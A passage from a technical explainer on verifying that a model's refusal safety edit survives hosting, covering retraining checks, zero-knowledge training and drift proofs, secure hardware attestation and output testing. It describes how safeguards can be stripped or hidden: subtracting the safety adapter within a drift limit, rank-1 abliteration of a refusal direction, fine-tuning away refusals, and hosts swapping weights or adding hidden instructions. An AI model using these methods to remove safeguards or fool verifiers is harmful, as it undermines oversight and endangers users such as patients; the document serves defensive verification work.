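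The only complication is rounding. Developers often publish weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, in which neighbouring numbers around 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. If the adapter adds 0.0002 to a weight of 0.02, the stored weight changes by two steps, or 0.00024. If it adds 0.00005, the stored weight doesn't change. A tool that rounds the product UV before adding it to W0 can therefore produce a different file from a tool that rounds only at the end. So A should name the merging tool, its version and the number format, much as B should name its quantizer.

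If A publishes W0 and W1 but not the adapter, anyone can subtract W0 from W1 to recover the whole edit, apart from rounding error. The verifier still has no declared edit to compare it with.

An exact match proves that W1 is W0 plus this adapter, without anyone having to trust A. It doesn't show where the adapter came from. To check whether A trained it on 12,000 examples of refusals, a verifier has to repeat the training or find a substitute for repeating it.

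### Repeating the training

To retrain the adapter, the verifier needs W0, the training examples in their original order, the code, the settings and the random seeds. The computation is manageable, since the adapters Arif and colleagues compared took about two hours each to train. A will probably be more reluctant to hand over the examples, but a regulator could examine them in confidence.

Even an honest rerun can produce different weights. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total is then 1.01.

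A graphics processor splits long sums among many small units that work in parallel. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang explain in their June 2026 proposal, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, that the order of addition then depends on how the processor schedules the work. Two training runs can therefore differ even on the same machine, which did not happen with Liu and Tsai's quantizations. Errors also spread further in training than in quantization, because each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced. A difference in the last digit at the first step can affect every later step.

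Developers can force the processor to add numbers in a fixed order. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that this slowed training by 1.6% to 8.2% for a Llama model with 7 billion weights on eight graphics processors. Fixing the order is harder for larger models because developers often split a single matrix across several processors, which must then combine their partial sums. Existing ways of fixing the order for these exchanges reduce communication speed by 64% to 89%. The proposal calls for custom software to avoid this slowdown.

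The verifier also needs hardware and software that match A's. Without them, an honest rerun will probably produce weights close to W1 but not identical. The verifier must then decide how large a difference to accept, and a dishonest developer could try to hide a change within that allowance.

### Checking parts of a training run

A customer can check a training run without repeating all of it or seeing the weights. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTune, a system that lets customers do this when they pay a provider to fine-tune a secret model. The hospital might use it if it supplied its own refusal examples and C did the training.

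AFTune divides the training run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few training steps. During training, the provider saves the numbers that enter and leave each block and sends hashes of them to the customer. The customer later picks some blocks to check. A trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor, recomputes these blocks from the saved numbers and reports to the customer whether the results match. Neighbouring blocks share their boundary values, so a provider that invents numbers for one block creates a mismatch in the next unless it falsifies that block too.

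Checking in blocks avoids having to train inside the protected area, which made even a small image model 31 times slower. The protected area in the experiments had only 16 gigabytes of memory, too little for the larger models. Jin and colleagues measured these costs for training on 2,048 examples:

| Model and type of training | Ordinary time | Time with AFTune | Data saved | Time to check one block |
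|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion weights, all weights | 63 s | 76 s | 146 GB | 48 s |
| Qwen, 14 billion weights, all weights | 114 s | 136 s | 214 GB | 58 s |
| Llama, 8 billion weights, adapter | 45 s | 53 s | 118 GB | 24 s |
| Qwen, 14 billion weights, adapter | 80 s | 92 s | 160 GB | 40 s |

Training slows by 15% to 21%, which seems tolerable, but storage is more of a burden. A run on 12,000 examples of similar length would produce about 700 gigabytes of data for the smaller model's adapter, although the provider can delete it after the audit. A provider without the space can keep only the hashes and repeat the whole training run if the customer asks for a check.

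The customer usually checks only a sample of the blocks. If a provider has tampered with 100 of 1,000 blocks, ten random checks have about a 65% chance of finding at least one. That estimate can be much too optimistic for a safety edit, because the tampering may fit in one block. Guo and colleagues broke models' refusals with 100 harmless examples. In batches of 16, these take seven training steps, which fit inside a single eight-step block.

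A run on 12,000 examples has about 750 blocks if the smaller model's 32 layers are checked four at a time. If C swapped in 100 examples of its own and then trained on them correctly, only the blocks that take in the examples or the expected answers would reveal the switch. There might be two of these, and ten random checks would find one less than 3% of the time. Jin and colleagues therefore suggest checking the first group of layers for every step if the customer is worried about the data. This takes 94 checks, or about 40 minutes on one machine, and would catch the switch.

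AFTune allows for small rounding differences between the graphics processor used for training and the processor used to check it. To see whether a provider could exploit this allowance, Jin and colleagues looked for the smallest weight changes that would plant a backdoor or alter a chosen answer. These were orders of magnitude larger than the rounding differences. A provider might instead push the weights slightly in the same direction at every checkpoint, so the allowance has to be small enough for the whole run as well as for one block.

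### Proving the training without showing it

If A wants to keep both the data and the weights secret, and the regulator doesn't want to rely on a protected processor, A could use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. A translates the training calculation into a very long list of equations. If A did the calculation correctly, it has numbers that satisfy all of them. A then produces a short file that would be practically impossible to make without such numbers, and the regulator checks the file.

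*VeriLoRA* introduced the first system of this kind for training adapters. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, it can handle models with up to 13 billion weights and takes about 250 seconds to prove one training step.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol for proving a complete fine-tuning run. Before training, A publishes hashes of W0 and the settings, and a commitment to the dataset. For each step, A proves that the examples came from this dataset, that it calculated the update as declared, and that it changed only the adapter. Each proof includes hashes of the model before and after the step, so A can't skip or reorder steps. Software then combines the proofs into one.

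With a rank-8 adapter and texts of 2,048 units, each step took 16.8 seconds to prove. A rank-16 adapter took 31.2 seconds, and doubling the text length raised the rank-8 time to 40 seconds. The final proof was about 4.1 megabytes, and a laptop could check it in 0.18 seconds. When the researchers changed the learning rate partway through a run, the proof failed, as it should.

At this speed, A could prove a run on 12,000 examples, in batches of 64, in about 53 minutes. At VeriLoRA's 250 seconds per step, the same run would take 13 hours. Which estimate is more relevant to A is hard to say, because Akgül and colleagues don't name the base model or give its size when they describe their experiments. If proving time were proportional to model size, VeriLoRA would take 16.8 seconds per step for a model with a little under a billion weights, but the two systems also used different hardware and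 perhaps different batch sizes.

A proof of training shows that A trained on the dataset it committed to, which A's provenance statement alone does not establish. Akgül and colleagues can also prove facts about the mixture, for instance that medical examples made up no more than 5% of a pass through the data. But these proofs don't check whether the examples are labeled correctly. If A labels an example "refusal" and it teaches the model to comply, the proof is still valid. To detect this, the regulator would have to ask A to reveal at least some of the examples.

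These proofs also require exact arithmetic on whole numbers, while graphics processors use rounded decimals. Akgül and colleagues convert the weights to fixed-point numbers and approximate some of the model's functions. The resulting models were slightly worse at predicting text, with perplexity 2.2% to 3.0% higher than after ordinary fine-tuning. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that such a proof covers a different calculation from the one the graphics processor performed.

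Their own proposal is meant to cover the actual calculation, for models with hundreds of billions of weights. The developer would first commit to the architecture, data and initial weights. During training, the graphics processors would hash six sets of intermediate results in every layer, and independent devices would record the traffic between machines. An auditor could then ask the developer to repeat a particular step and produce a zero-knowledge proof that a random sample of its calculations was correct and matched the earlier hashes. The traffic records would make it harder for a developer to invent hashes for a training run that never happened.

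Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the developer's training cost for a model like the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1. An earlier estimate put the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs of training at a factor of about 500,000. The 2% to 10% estimate excludes the cost of making the proofs, and nobody has built the system yet. The team thinks a deployable prototype would take about three years and lists thirteen open problems.

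It would also do little for safety edits at first, because the design covers only the initial training of models that use all of their weights for every input. It doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, which developers often use to make models safer.

### Proving that the change is small

In April 2026, researchers proposed a cheaper kind of proof that ignores the training and covers only the result. Let W* be the model C says it runs and Δ the drift, W* − W0. C keeps W* secret but publishes a commitment to it, and then proves that Δ stays within an agreed limit. The limit can apply to any of three properties:

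- The norm, which measures the overall size of the change. The designers use the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes: ‖Δ‖F = √(Σ Δij²). If an edit moves every weight in a 4096 by 4096 matrix by 0.0002, its norm is 0.0002 × 4096, or 0.82.
- The rank. A rank-8 adapter produces a change of rank 8 at most.
- The sparsity, meaning the number of weights that changed at all.

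The norm proof relies on random projections. The verifier assigns a random plus or minus sign to each entry of Δ, and C adds up the entries with those signs. Suppose Δ has two entries, 0.3 and −0.4, so its norm is 0.5. The four possible sign patterns give sums of −0.1, 0.7, −0.7 and 0.1. The average of their squares is 0.25, which is the square of the norm. The same holds for any number of entries, so a few dozen random sums are enough to estimate the norm of a matrix with millions of entries fairly well. C proves that each sum is below a threshold without revealing the sum. C has to commit to W* before it learns the signs, since otherwise it could choose changes that cancel out.

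The rank proof turns Δ into a polynomial in two variables, with the entries of the matrix as coefficients. If Δ has rank 8 or less, this polynomial is a sum of eight products, each of a polynomial in X and a polynomial in Y:

PΔ(X, Y) = f1(X)g1(Y) + … + f8(X)g8(Y)

C commits to the sixteen smaller polynomials, and the verifier checks the equation at one random point. If the two sides are different polynomials, they agree at so few points that the chance of passing is below 1 in 2^243.

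To show that the edit is sparse, C commits to a list of the changed positions and the change at each one. The verifier checks that the list is short enough. It then multiplies the weights before and after the edit by the same random numbers, adds up each set, and checks that the listed changes account for the whole difference between the two totals. An unlisted change would almost certainly make this last check fail.

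These are the reported costs for a 4096 by 4096 matrix:

| Limit | Proof size | Time to make | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm, with 40 projections | 67 KB | 19 s | 0.39 ms |
| Rank of at most 8 | 2.2 KB | 29 s | 0.02 ms |
| At most 100 changed weights | 15 KB | 49 s | 0.10 ms |

The proofs were just as small for a matrix four times as large. In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights. Generating proofs for all its parts took 6.2 minutes on one processor core. The proofs totaled 1.7 megabytes, compared with 216 megabytes for the full set of changes. Another version of the work reports 8.2 minutes and 3.8 megabytes for a model with 7 billion weights, using one high-end graphics processor. The GPT-2 prototype simulates part of the cryptography, so a finished system would probably be slower.

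Rounding can make an honest A fail a test that sets an exact limit on rank. When A merges a rank-8 adapter and stores the result in 16 bits, rounding adds a tiny, irregular error to each weight, so the difference between the stored W1 and W0 has a rank much higher than 8. A could avoid this by keeping the adapter separate or by using a number format that stores the sum exactly. The designers list changes in precision among the cases they have yet to cover.

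### Problems in the published arguments

The argument for the norm proof contains a mistake. To prove that a model with too much drift will fail, the designers must show that at least one of its random sums will probably exceed the threshold. They apply an inequality that limits how often a sum is unusually large as though it limited how often a sum is small. As they write it, raising the threshold would make a sum less likely to fall below it, when it should be more likely.

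The mistake matters because the published threshold is high. If ε is the agreed limit on the norm, m the number of projections and δ the accepted error rate, the threshold is ε√(2 ln(2m/δ)). With 40 projections and an error rate of 0.5%, this is 4.4ε. If the true drift is 1.5ε, each projection exceeds the threshold only about 0.3% of the time, and at least one of the 40 exceeds it about 13% of the time. The drift would have to reach about 2.9ε before the check detected it 99.5% of the time.

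In the reported experiment, the check rejected 498 of 500 models with a drift of 1.5ε, so the prototype presumably used a stricter test than the published one. The problem looks fixable, because averaging the squares of the 40 sums would estimate the norm with a typical error of about 11%, and more projections would reduce that error. But until someone corrects the proof, a regulator shouldn't rely on its stated error rate.

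The designers also argue that short proofs are possible only for drift with a special structure. If a rule lets someone change any tenth of a model's weights in any way, they argue, a proof of compliance must grow in proportion to the number of weights. They compare this to a known problem in which Alice and Bob each hold a long string and want to know whether the strings are nearly the same. If Alice may send only one message, it must be about as long as her string. They say a short drift proof would let Alice solve the problem with a short message, which would contradict that result.

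The published sketch has a gap because Alice would have to make the proof, which requires both strings. Even if the designers can fill the gap, the result applies only to proofs that hold against a cheat with unlimited computing power. Practical proofs, including theirs, assume that nobody can break the underlying cryptography. Their comparison includes a general-purpose system whose norm proof is only 192 bytes, though making one for a 4096 by 4096 matrix takes about 11 hours. In practice, special structure seems to make proofs faster to produce rather than shorter.

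For a single matrix, a limit on the size of the weight change Δ also limits how much the matrix's output can change. The spectral norm of Δ is the largest factor by which Δ can stretch any input, and it is never greater than the Frobenius norm. If the Frobenius norm is at most ε, the output can therefore change by at most ε times the length of the input. A limit of ε on the spectral norm does not guarantee the same limit on the Frobenius norm, because a rank-8 change with a spectral norm of ε can have a Frobenius norm of up to √8 × ε, or about 2.8ε.

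For a whole model, the designers multiply ε by a constant that reflects how strongly the model can amplify a change. They acknowledge that the resulting limit can be much larger than the real effect. The limit also would not protect a refusal if the model scored "Sorry" and "Sure" almost equally as the first word of an answer, because a small change could then reverse their order.

### A drift limit cannot tell adding from removing

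Drift limits have a more basic problem for safety edits, which better proofs wouldn't solve. Suppose A's edit is an adapter, so that

W1 = W0 + UV.

To undo the edit, C subtracts the same product:

W0 = W1 + (−UV).

Changing the sign of every number in a matrix doesn't change its rank, norm or number of non-zero entries. So if A can add the edit to W0 within a limit on any of these properties, C can remove it from W1 within the same limit.

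C doesn't even have to remove anything if the limit is relative to W0. W0 differs from itself by nothing, so it passes every test for small drift. These are the results for a limit of rank 8, where XY is some unrelated rank-8 adapter:

| Weights C runs | Change from W0 | Change from W1 | Contains A's edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | UV, passes | None, passes | Yes |
| W0 | None, passes | −UV, passes | No |
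| W0 − UV | −UV, passes | −2UV, passes | No, the reverse of it |
| W0 + XY | XY, passes | XY − UV, usually fails | No |

A regulator could require a minimum drift from W0 as well as a maximum. The minimum would exclude W0 itself but not W0 − UV or W0 + XY.

The designers' advice on choosing a limit leaves more room to remove an edit without exceeding the limit. If a company trains a rank-r adapter but the verifier isn't sure of the method in advance, the designers suggest allowing a rank of 2r as a safety margin. Suppose a firm adds a rank-8 adapter for medical text to W1 under a limit of 16. It could also subtract A's edit, because the combined change has a rank of at most 8 + 8. The proof would be valid, and the firm could truthfully describe the model as a medical version of W1 that had stayed within its drift limit.

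The designers expect limits to help. They argue that removing safeguards or planting a backdoor typically takes large or coordinated changes to the weights, whereas ordinary fine-tuning produces small, low-rank ones. An attacker would then have to accept a weaker attack or risk exceeding the limit. The designers say the proofs limit changes to the weights rather than to the model's behaviour, and that someone should test the behaviour too.

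The evidence for a reliable gap is weak, at least for refusals. Guo and colleagues' 100 harmless examples broke them through ordinary fine-tuning. Training only an adapter reduced the damage but did not prevent it. Abliteration can be an even simpler change than an adapter. In its standard form, someone finds a direction r in the model's internal activity that is associated with refusing, and removes that direction from a matrix's output. With r scaled to length 1, the change is

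Δ = −r(rᵀW),

which has rank 1. A limit of rank 8 would allow it in every matrix.

A limit on the norm might not stop abliteration either. If the weights of a 4096 by 4096 matrix have a standard deviation of 0.02, and r is no more prominent in the matrix than other directions, the norm of Δ is about 0.02 × √4096, or 1.3. The designers mention a rule of thumb that sets the limit at two to three times the norm of legitimate updates. The safety edit in the earlier example had a norm of 0.82, so the limit would be 1.6 to 2.5 and abliteration would pass.

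*What Broke & Why* found that an adapter run changed the weights by only a seventh as much as a full fine-tuning run. If the limit on weight change has to allow both kinds of legitimate update, it will also allow changes several times larger than undoing an adapter edit requires. *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models whose weights had moved a similar distance from their starting values could differ widely in their abilities outside the task they were trained for.

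Drift limits can't show the hospital whether the refusals are there, but they may still be useful for other purposes. If C keeps its customised model secret, a proof of small drift would show that the model derives from W0 rather than from a cheaper, unrelated one. A very strict sparsity limit would also leave an attacker few weights to change.

### Binding the proof to the declared edit

To verify the safety edit, the regulator has to check that the weights changed in a particular way, not just that the change was small. If the files are public, it can merge the adapter into W0 again and compare the result with W*. If C wants to keep its weights secret, it can commit to W* and prove that W* − W0 equals the UV that A declared.

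Most of the machinery exists already. The sparsity proof checks that a list of changes accounts for the entire difference between two models, and the same random check would work with A's adapter in place of the list. The verifier chooses random numbers R, one for each weight, and checks that

⟨R, W*⟩ = ⟨R, W0⟩ + ⟨R, UV⟩,

where ⟨R, W⟩ means multiplying each weight by its random number and adding up the results. W0 fails this check because UV is missing, and W0 − UV fails because the sign is wrong. An additional backdoor outside the declared edit fails too, unless its contribution happens to cancel out, which is extremely unlikely. As with the rank proof, A would have to define the rounding exactly.

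A could keep the adapter secret as well, publishing only a commitment to it. The proof would then show that C's model contains the edit A committed to, and A could reveal that edit to the regulator in confidence. Someone would still have to test what the edit does, since A might have committed to a useless or harmful one.

An exact check no longer works once another firm has legitimately fine-tuned W1. Call the new model W2. An inspector with the weights can measure how far the later training moved back along A's edit:

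c = ⟨W2 − W1, UV⟩ / ⟨UV, UV⟩

If c is 0, the later change has no overall component along the edit. If c is −1, that component cancels the edit completely, as when someone restores W0. Averaging W1 with W0 gives −0.5. Computing c would expose the medical firm that hid its subtraction of the edit in its own adapter, unless the firm's training happened to move the weights back in the edit's direction.

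A value near 0 would not show that the refusals survived. Abliteration may change the weights in a direction largely unrelated to UV, and harmless fine-tuning can override the refusals without reversing the edit. The firm could provide a proof of its own training of W2, which would at least show which data it used and that it started from W1. The hospital would then need a new safety test.

All of these checks also concern a file or a commitment, and C could still use different weights to answer the hospital's patients.

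## Using secure hardware to show which weights a server runs

C could in principle attach a zero-knowledge proof to every answer to show that Q produced it, but the research institute MIRI notes in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that this slows a model down by several orders of magnitude. Secure hardware is much faster, but the hospital has to trust the company that made the chip.

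### How a chip reports what it has loaded

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that has encrypted memory and keeps out other software, including the server's own operating system. On current servers it usually holds a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Models run mostly on graphics processors, so these need protection too. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a set of design principles from the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, gives NVIDIA's H100 as an example of a graphics processor with this protection built in.

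As the virtual machine starts, the system hashes each piece of software before running it. It keeps a running value, m, and updates it for each piece:

m_new = H(m_old, H(next piece))

The final value of m, called the measurement, depends on every piece and the order in which the pieces load. Software can add to m but can't restore an earlier value, so a malicious program that loads third can't erase the evidence that it loaded.

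Before a patient's question leaves the hospital, the hospital's software can check C's server as follows:

1. It sends the server a random number that it has never used before.
2. The server, which has created a pair of encryption keys inside the protected area, asks the chip for a report.
3. The chip signs a report containing the measurement, the random number and the server's public key.
4. The hospital's software checks that the signature traces back to the chip maker, that nobody has revoked the chip's key, and that the random number is the right one.
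5. It compares the measurement with a published value.
6. If everything matches, it encrypts the question with the server's public key and sends it.

The random number prevents C from replaying an old report. The public key prevents C from forwarding a genuine report from an honest server and then answering the question on another machine, because that machine couldn't decrypt the question.

NVIDIA runs a service that checks reports from the graphics processor and the main processor together. The company says this check typically happens once, at startup, so it doesn't slow down individual answers.

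### Weights that load after the measurement

The measurement describes the machine as it starts, but a server loads its weights from disk later. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs open models on secure hardware, points out that a basic report therefore doesn't cover the weights. C could start an approved server program, obtain a valid report and then load W0.

Tinfoil's solution is a free tool called Modelwrap, which puts a hash of the weights into the measurement before the weights themselves arrive.

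The first step is a public commitment. Modelwrap downloads a specific revision of a model from Hugging Face and packs it into a read-only disk image. The same files always produce the same image. Modelwrap then divides the image into 4-kilobyte blocks and hashes them in a Merkle tree, which reduces the image to a single 32-byte root hash.

Next, Tinfoil passes the root hash to the operating system in the command that starts it. The measurement includes this command, so a different root hash gives a different measurement.

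The last step enforces the commitment. Whenever the server program reads a block of weights, a part of Linux called dm-verity hashes the block and checks it against the root hash. If they don't match, the program gets a read error instead of the data. Android phones have checked their system software this way since 2013.

C could change Modelwrap's root hash, as it could change the expected hash in the KServe proposal, but then the measurement would no longer match and the hospital's software would not send the question. Checking every read also protects against someone swapping the files on disk just after a signature check.

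Modelwrap stores a 32-byte hash for each 4,096-byte block, which adds about 0.8% to a model's size, and Tinfoil measured the same increase. Packing a 183-gigabyte model took about four minutes. The main overhead is in loading, since reading a model from a fast disk for the first time took about 80% longer. Once the weights are in the graphics processor's memory, dm-verity is no longer involved and the model runs at full speed. These are the vendor's own figures, but the tool is open source, so others can repeat the measurements.

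Anyone can verify the root hash of a public model by running Modelwrap on the same revision. They can't look the hash up in the developer's signature, because the signature covers the original files and Modelwrap hashes a disk image. With a secret model, users can confirm that the weights haven't changed, but not what they are. Someone with access to the model could tell users more, for example by running a safety test inside the protected area and publishing the signed result.

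### Apple's log and the laboratories' designs

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, announced in 2024, is a much larger system built on the same idea. It handles requests that are too demanding for the model on an iPhone or Mac. Apple records the measurement of every server software release in a public log, and it can't remove an entry without being detected. The user's device encrypts requests only to servers whose measurements appear in the log. The servers run only code that Apple has signed, and staff can't log in to them remotely.

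The log makes it hard for Apple to give one customer different software from everyone else without leaving a trace. Researchers can download and examine the software for each entry, but Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish it, so a bad release could be in use for weeks before outsiders could inspect it.

Apple protects its model files from alteration in the same way as its code, and each request specifies which model to use. But the system's stated requirements concern the privacy of users' data. They don't include letting users identify the weights that produced an answer, which is the main purpose of Modelwrap. Apple also writes the software, approves it and chooses the model, whereas the hospital wants evidence about a model that A edited and C runs.

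Other companies' published designs also focus on privacy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish between protecting the user's data and protecting the model. In their design, the model's owner must be able to confirm which software receives the weights, but letting users confirm which software receives their data is optional. Users who can't confirm this have to trust the model's owner. A host could therefore offer confidential computing without giving the hospital any way to check its server.

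*Security Model*, from the AI developer Cohere, describes the company's encrypted service and lists who could read a customer's data in an ordinary hosted service, including Cohere. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that a service run by Intel checks the hardware reports. If the server uses an Intel processor, the customer relies on Intel both to make the chip and to judge its report.

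Google launched its Private AI Compute service with weaker evidence, an outside review of the design by the security consultancy NCC Group (2025). The review covered the system for matching programs to a public log. An audit can examine things that a measurement can't, such as whether the code is well written, but it describes the system only as it was at the time. Google also promised to add attestation later that would let others verify more for themselves.

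### Checking weights on the graphics processor

Modelwrap checks the weights as they are read from disk. Two pieces of work from October 2025 instead check them on the graphics processor, where the model runs.

*Sentry* hashes a model's weights after they reach the graphics processor's memory. The main processor took up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion weights, depending on the hash. The graphics processor was up to 269 times faster. If the slowest hash also had the largest speedup, the check would have taken about a tenth of a second. The speedup was smaller for SHA-256, the hash in most of the provenance examples above, because ordinary processors have special instructions for it. For that hash, the graphics processor was at most 30 times faster on the main test machine and 52 times faster on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

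The largest model tested, GPT2-XL, is small by current standards. At the same rates, checking a 140-gigabyte model would take about seven minutes on the main processor and under two seconds on the graphics processor, although a model that large would have to be split across several graphics processors or checked in parts.

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, from Intel Labs, reports a similar speedup, from minutes to seconds for a 100-gigabyte model. Copying the model between the two processors sets a lower limit of about three seconds, at the 32 gigabytes per second that Intel gives for their connection. One of the paper's example commands runs the check every 30 seconds. Repeating it could detect someone altering the weights in memory after loading, which Modelwrap would miss.

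Neither system would convince the hospital by itself. *Sentry* assumes that whoever runs the check is honest. Here C would run it, and C could check Q and then serve another model. The checking program needs to be part of the measured software, so that C can't replace it unnoticed. The Intel design would do this through hardware attestation, which its paper lists as a future capability for a later generation of hardware. *Sentry* also suggests combining its checks with secure hardware.

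### Releasing weights only to approved software

In September 2026, the company OPAQUE published the Weight Custody Manifest, a draft standard for keeping a developer's weights secret on a customer's machines. Suppose a customer insists on running W1 on its own machines. A sends the weights encrypted, along with a signed list of the software measurements it accepts. According to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026), the customer's server then asks a key service for a one-time challenge and replies with a hardware report. The service checks the report and encrypts the model's key so that only that server can use it. If the measurement isn't on A's list, the server gets no key.

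OPAQUE's Imran Siddique describes the aim as protecting "the model from the customer". The hospital, by contrast, doesn't mind who else has the weights but wants to know which ones are used to answer its patients. A successful key release shows A that C's server runs approved software. The hospital learns nothing from the release unless it also receives a report bound to its own connection.

The standard could still help with safety edits to secret models. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, also by Siddique, explains that a server has to renew its permission regularly. If the permission lapses, the server must stop answering and erase the key. A could retire an unedited version by refusing to renew permission for it, which is much stronger than the expiry date on a provenance statement. This wouldn't work for W0 in the hospital example, because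 anyone can already download W0 without a key.

So far, the public evidence for the standard mostly concerns its logic. The demonstration runs as an ordinary program on an ordinary computer, with synthetic hardware reports and a placeholder for the model's key. In Siddique's run, it released the key for an approved measurement and refused it for a modified one. All 91 checks in the public test suite pass, but they also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of graphics processors. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. Anyone else who wants evidence about real hardware has to test the standard on their own machines.

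### What the hospital learns about C

If C adopts something like Modelwrap for Q and the hospital's software checks every connection, the hospital can establish the claim about execution, that C's server uses Q to produce the answers. A signature, rebuild or proof about a file can't establish this.

But the report contains only a measurement, so someone has to tell the hospital which measurement to expect. If the hospital takes it from C's website, C can publish the measurement of a file made from W0 and pass every check. The hospital would learn only that C runs the same file each day.

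To connect the measurement to the safety edit, the hospital needs the evidence from the earlier sections. Someone has to repack Q into a disk image and confirm the root hash. B's manifest and an independent rebuild link Q to W1, and A's provenance statement links W1 to the edit. A test on Q then has to show that the refusals survived quantization. If any of these steps is missing, the hospital knows which file it is using but not whether that file is safe.

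C will also update its server software, perhaps every few weeks, and each update changes the measurement even if the weights stay the same. The hospital can't review every version itself, but it could accept any version that an independent reviewer has approved and entered in a public log, provided the root hash for the weights is still correct.

### Adapters, prompts, filters and routing

The right weights can still give the wrong answers if C changes something around them. How much the report reveals depends on where C makes the change:

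| Change by C | Does the measurement reveal it? | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Loading an adapter while the server runs | Not by itself | Measured software that accepts only adapters with listed hashes |
| Adding hidden instructions | Yes, if they are in the measured files | Encrypting questions all the way to the protected area |
| Removing or changing a filter | Yes, if the filter is in the measured files | Running the filter inside the protected area |
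| Sending questions to another model | Not by itself | Measured software that can't forward them |

Adapters are the most direct threat to a safety edit. A server program that can load adapters has the same measurement whether or not it has loaded one, and an adapter that subtracts A's edit would leave Q unchanged on the disk. According to the Intel paper, current attestation systems can't cover a combination of models, adapters and prompt templates and still let someone verify each part efficiently. For one host with a fixed set-up, it is simpler to disable adapter loading or put the permitted adapters in the same disk image as the weights.

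Hosts often pass questions through other machines before they reach the model, and C could insert a line there telling the model to be less cautious. If the hospital encrypts the question with the key in the hardware report, those machines can't read or change it. Apple's system protects questions from its load balancers this way. The encryption would also disable a safety filter that C runs on a separate machine, so C would have to move the filter inside the protected area, where the measurement covers it.

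Routing is harder to rule out from a measurement alone, because the measured program's own code might send difficult questions to a larger model, or all questions to a cheaper one at busy times. Somebody has to read the code and check which outside connections it can make. NCC Group's review of Google's system covered the system's rules for outgoing requests. Siddique notes more generally that an approved measurement identifies software without showing that it is safe, since approval does not stop a program that can export data from doing so.

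All this reading takes a lot of work. Tinfoil runs a standard server program, vLLM, without modifying it, so reviewers don't have to examine a separate version for each host. But the hospital also needs to know the settings, such as how much text the model can take in. Tinfoil mentions hosts reducing this limit at busy times without telling users, and a model that no longer receives the start of a conversation may miss a warning sign there.

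### Trusting the chip and whoever holds it

The hospital must trust that the chip measures software correctly and that nobody else has the chip's signing key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that if this key leaks, an attacker can forge reports. The hospital can check whether the maker has revoked a key, but the maker can revoke it only after discovering the theft. Until then, as Pogorelec points out, a valid signature looks the same whether it came from the chip or from a thief.

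Researchers with physical access to the machines have defeated the current protections. This matters more for the hospital than for many other users of secure hardware, because C may own the servers. A dishonest C with a stolen chip key could send a report containing Q's root hash from a machine running W0.

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes physical attacks from what its product protects against, along with side channels (indirect clues such as timing or power use) and dishonest administrators of the service that checks reports or releases keys. NVIDIA does claim that a host's staff can't read the weights or the memory through the platform's normal controls. The product would probably protect the hospital if C changed files on a disk, but not if C opened the server and attached equipment to it.

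Apple, which makes its own chips for the original system, does plan for attackers with physical access. It photographs the components in high resolution during manufacture, seals each server with a tamper switch and has an outside observer monitor the checks when servers reach the data centre. It also hides users' identities from the machines that distribute requests, so an attacker who captured one server couldn't steer a chosen person's requests to it. A similar arrangement would make it harder for C to keep one rigged server just for the hospital.

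In June 2026 Apple began extending Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, describe the hardware as Intel processors, NVIDIA Blackwell graphics processors and Google's own Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that, for components that could leak user data, the evidence must come from at least two independent makers, so an attacker who stole one maker's key would still need another's. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the fleet, so a key stolen from a machine outside the fleet shouldn't be enough to join it. At launch, Apple said it would phase in the full protections over the summer.

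Physical security also needs human inspectors, since a chip can't report who has access to the building. Apple's *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026) includes an examination by the accounting firm Ernst & Young of the controls Apple had over setting up these servers from May 2025 to April 2026. Few hosts of C's size could afford all of this, but C could rent protected machines from a large cloud company. C would then need help from someone at that company to attack the hardware. If C insists on using its own machines, the hospital should treat the hardware report as one piece of evidence and also test the service from outside.

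## Testing a hosted model from outside

If C offers no hardware report, the hospital can still send C questions and study the answers. Because Q is public, the hospital can also run Q itself, or pay a laboratory to do so, and compare its answers with C's. If C's model were secret, the hospital could only compare C's current answers with earlier ones. The regulator may have even less access. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that outside auditors typically see only a fixed interface and can't control how the model picks its words.

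### Comparing answers with a trusted copy

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so two servers running the same file can answer the same question differently. An auditor therefore needs many answers. In a two-sample test, the auditor collects answers from both the host and a trusted copy of the model, then calculates how often one model would produce two sets this different by chance.

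Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare answers to the same prompt position by position. They count the positions at which two answers have the same token, the unit of text a model works with. They average this count over pairs of answers from the copy, pairs from the host, and mixed pairs with one answer from each:

D = copy average + host average − 2 × mixed average

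With made-up averages of 12, 14 and 10, D is 6. If both sides ran the same model, the three averages would be about equal and D would be near 0. To judge whether 6 is large, the auditor splits all the answers at random into two groups and recalculates D, repeating this many times. If fewer than 5% of these random splits give a D of 6 or more, the auditor concludes that the host's answers come from a different distribution.

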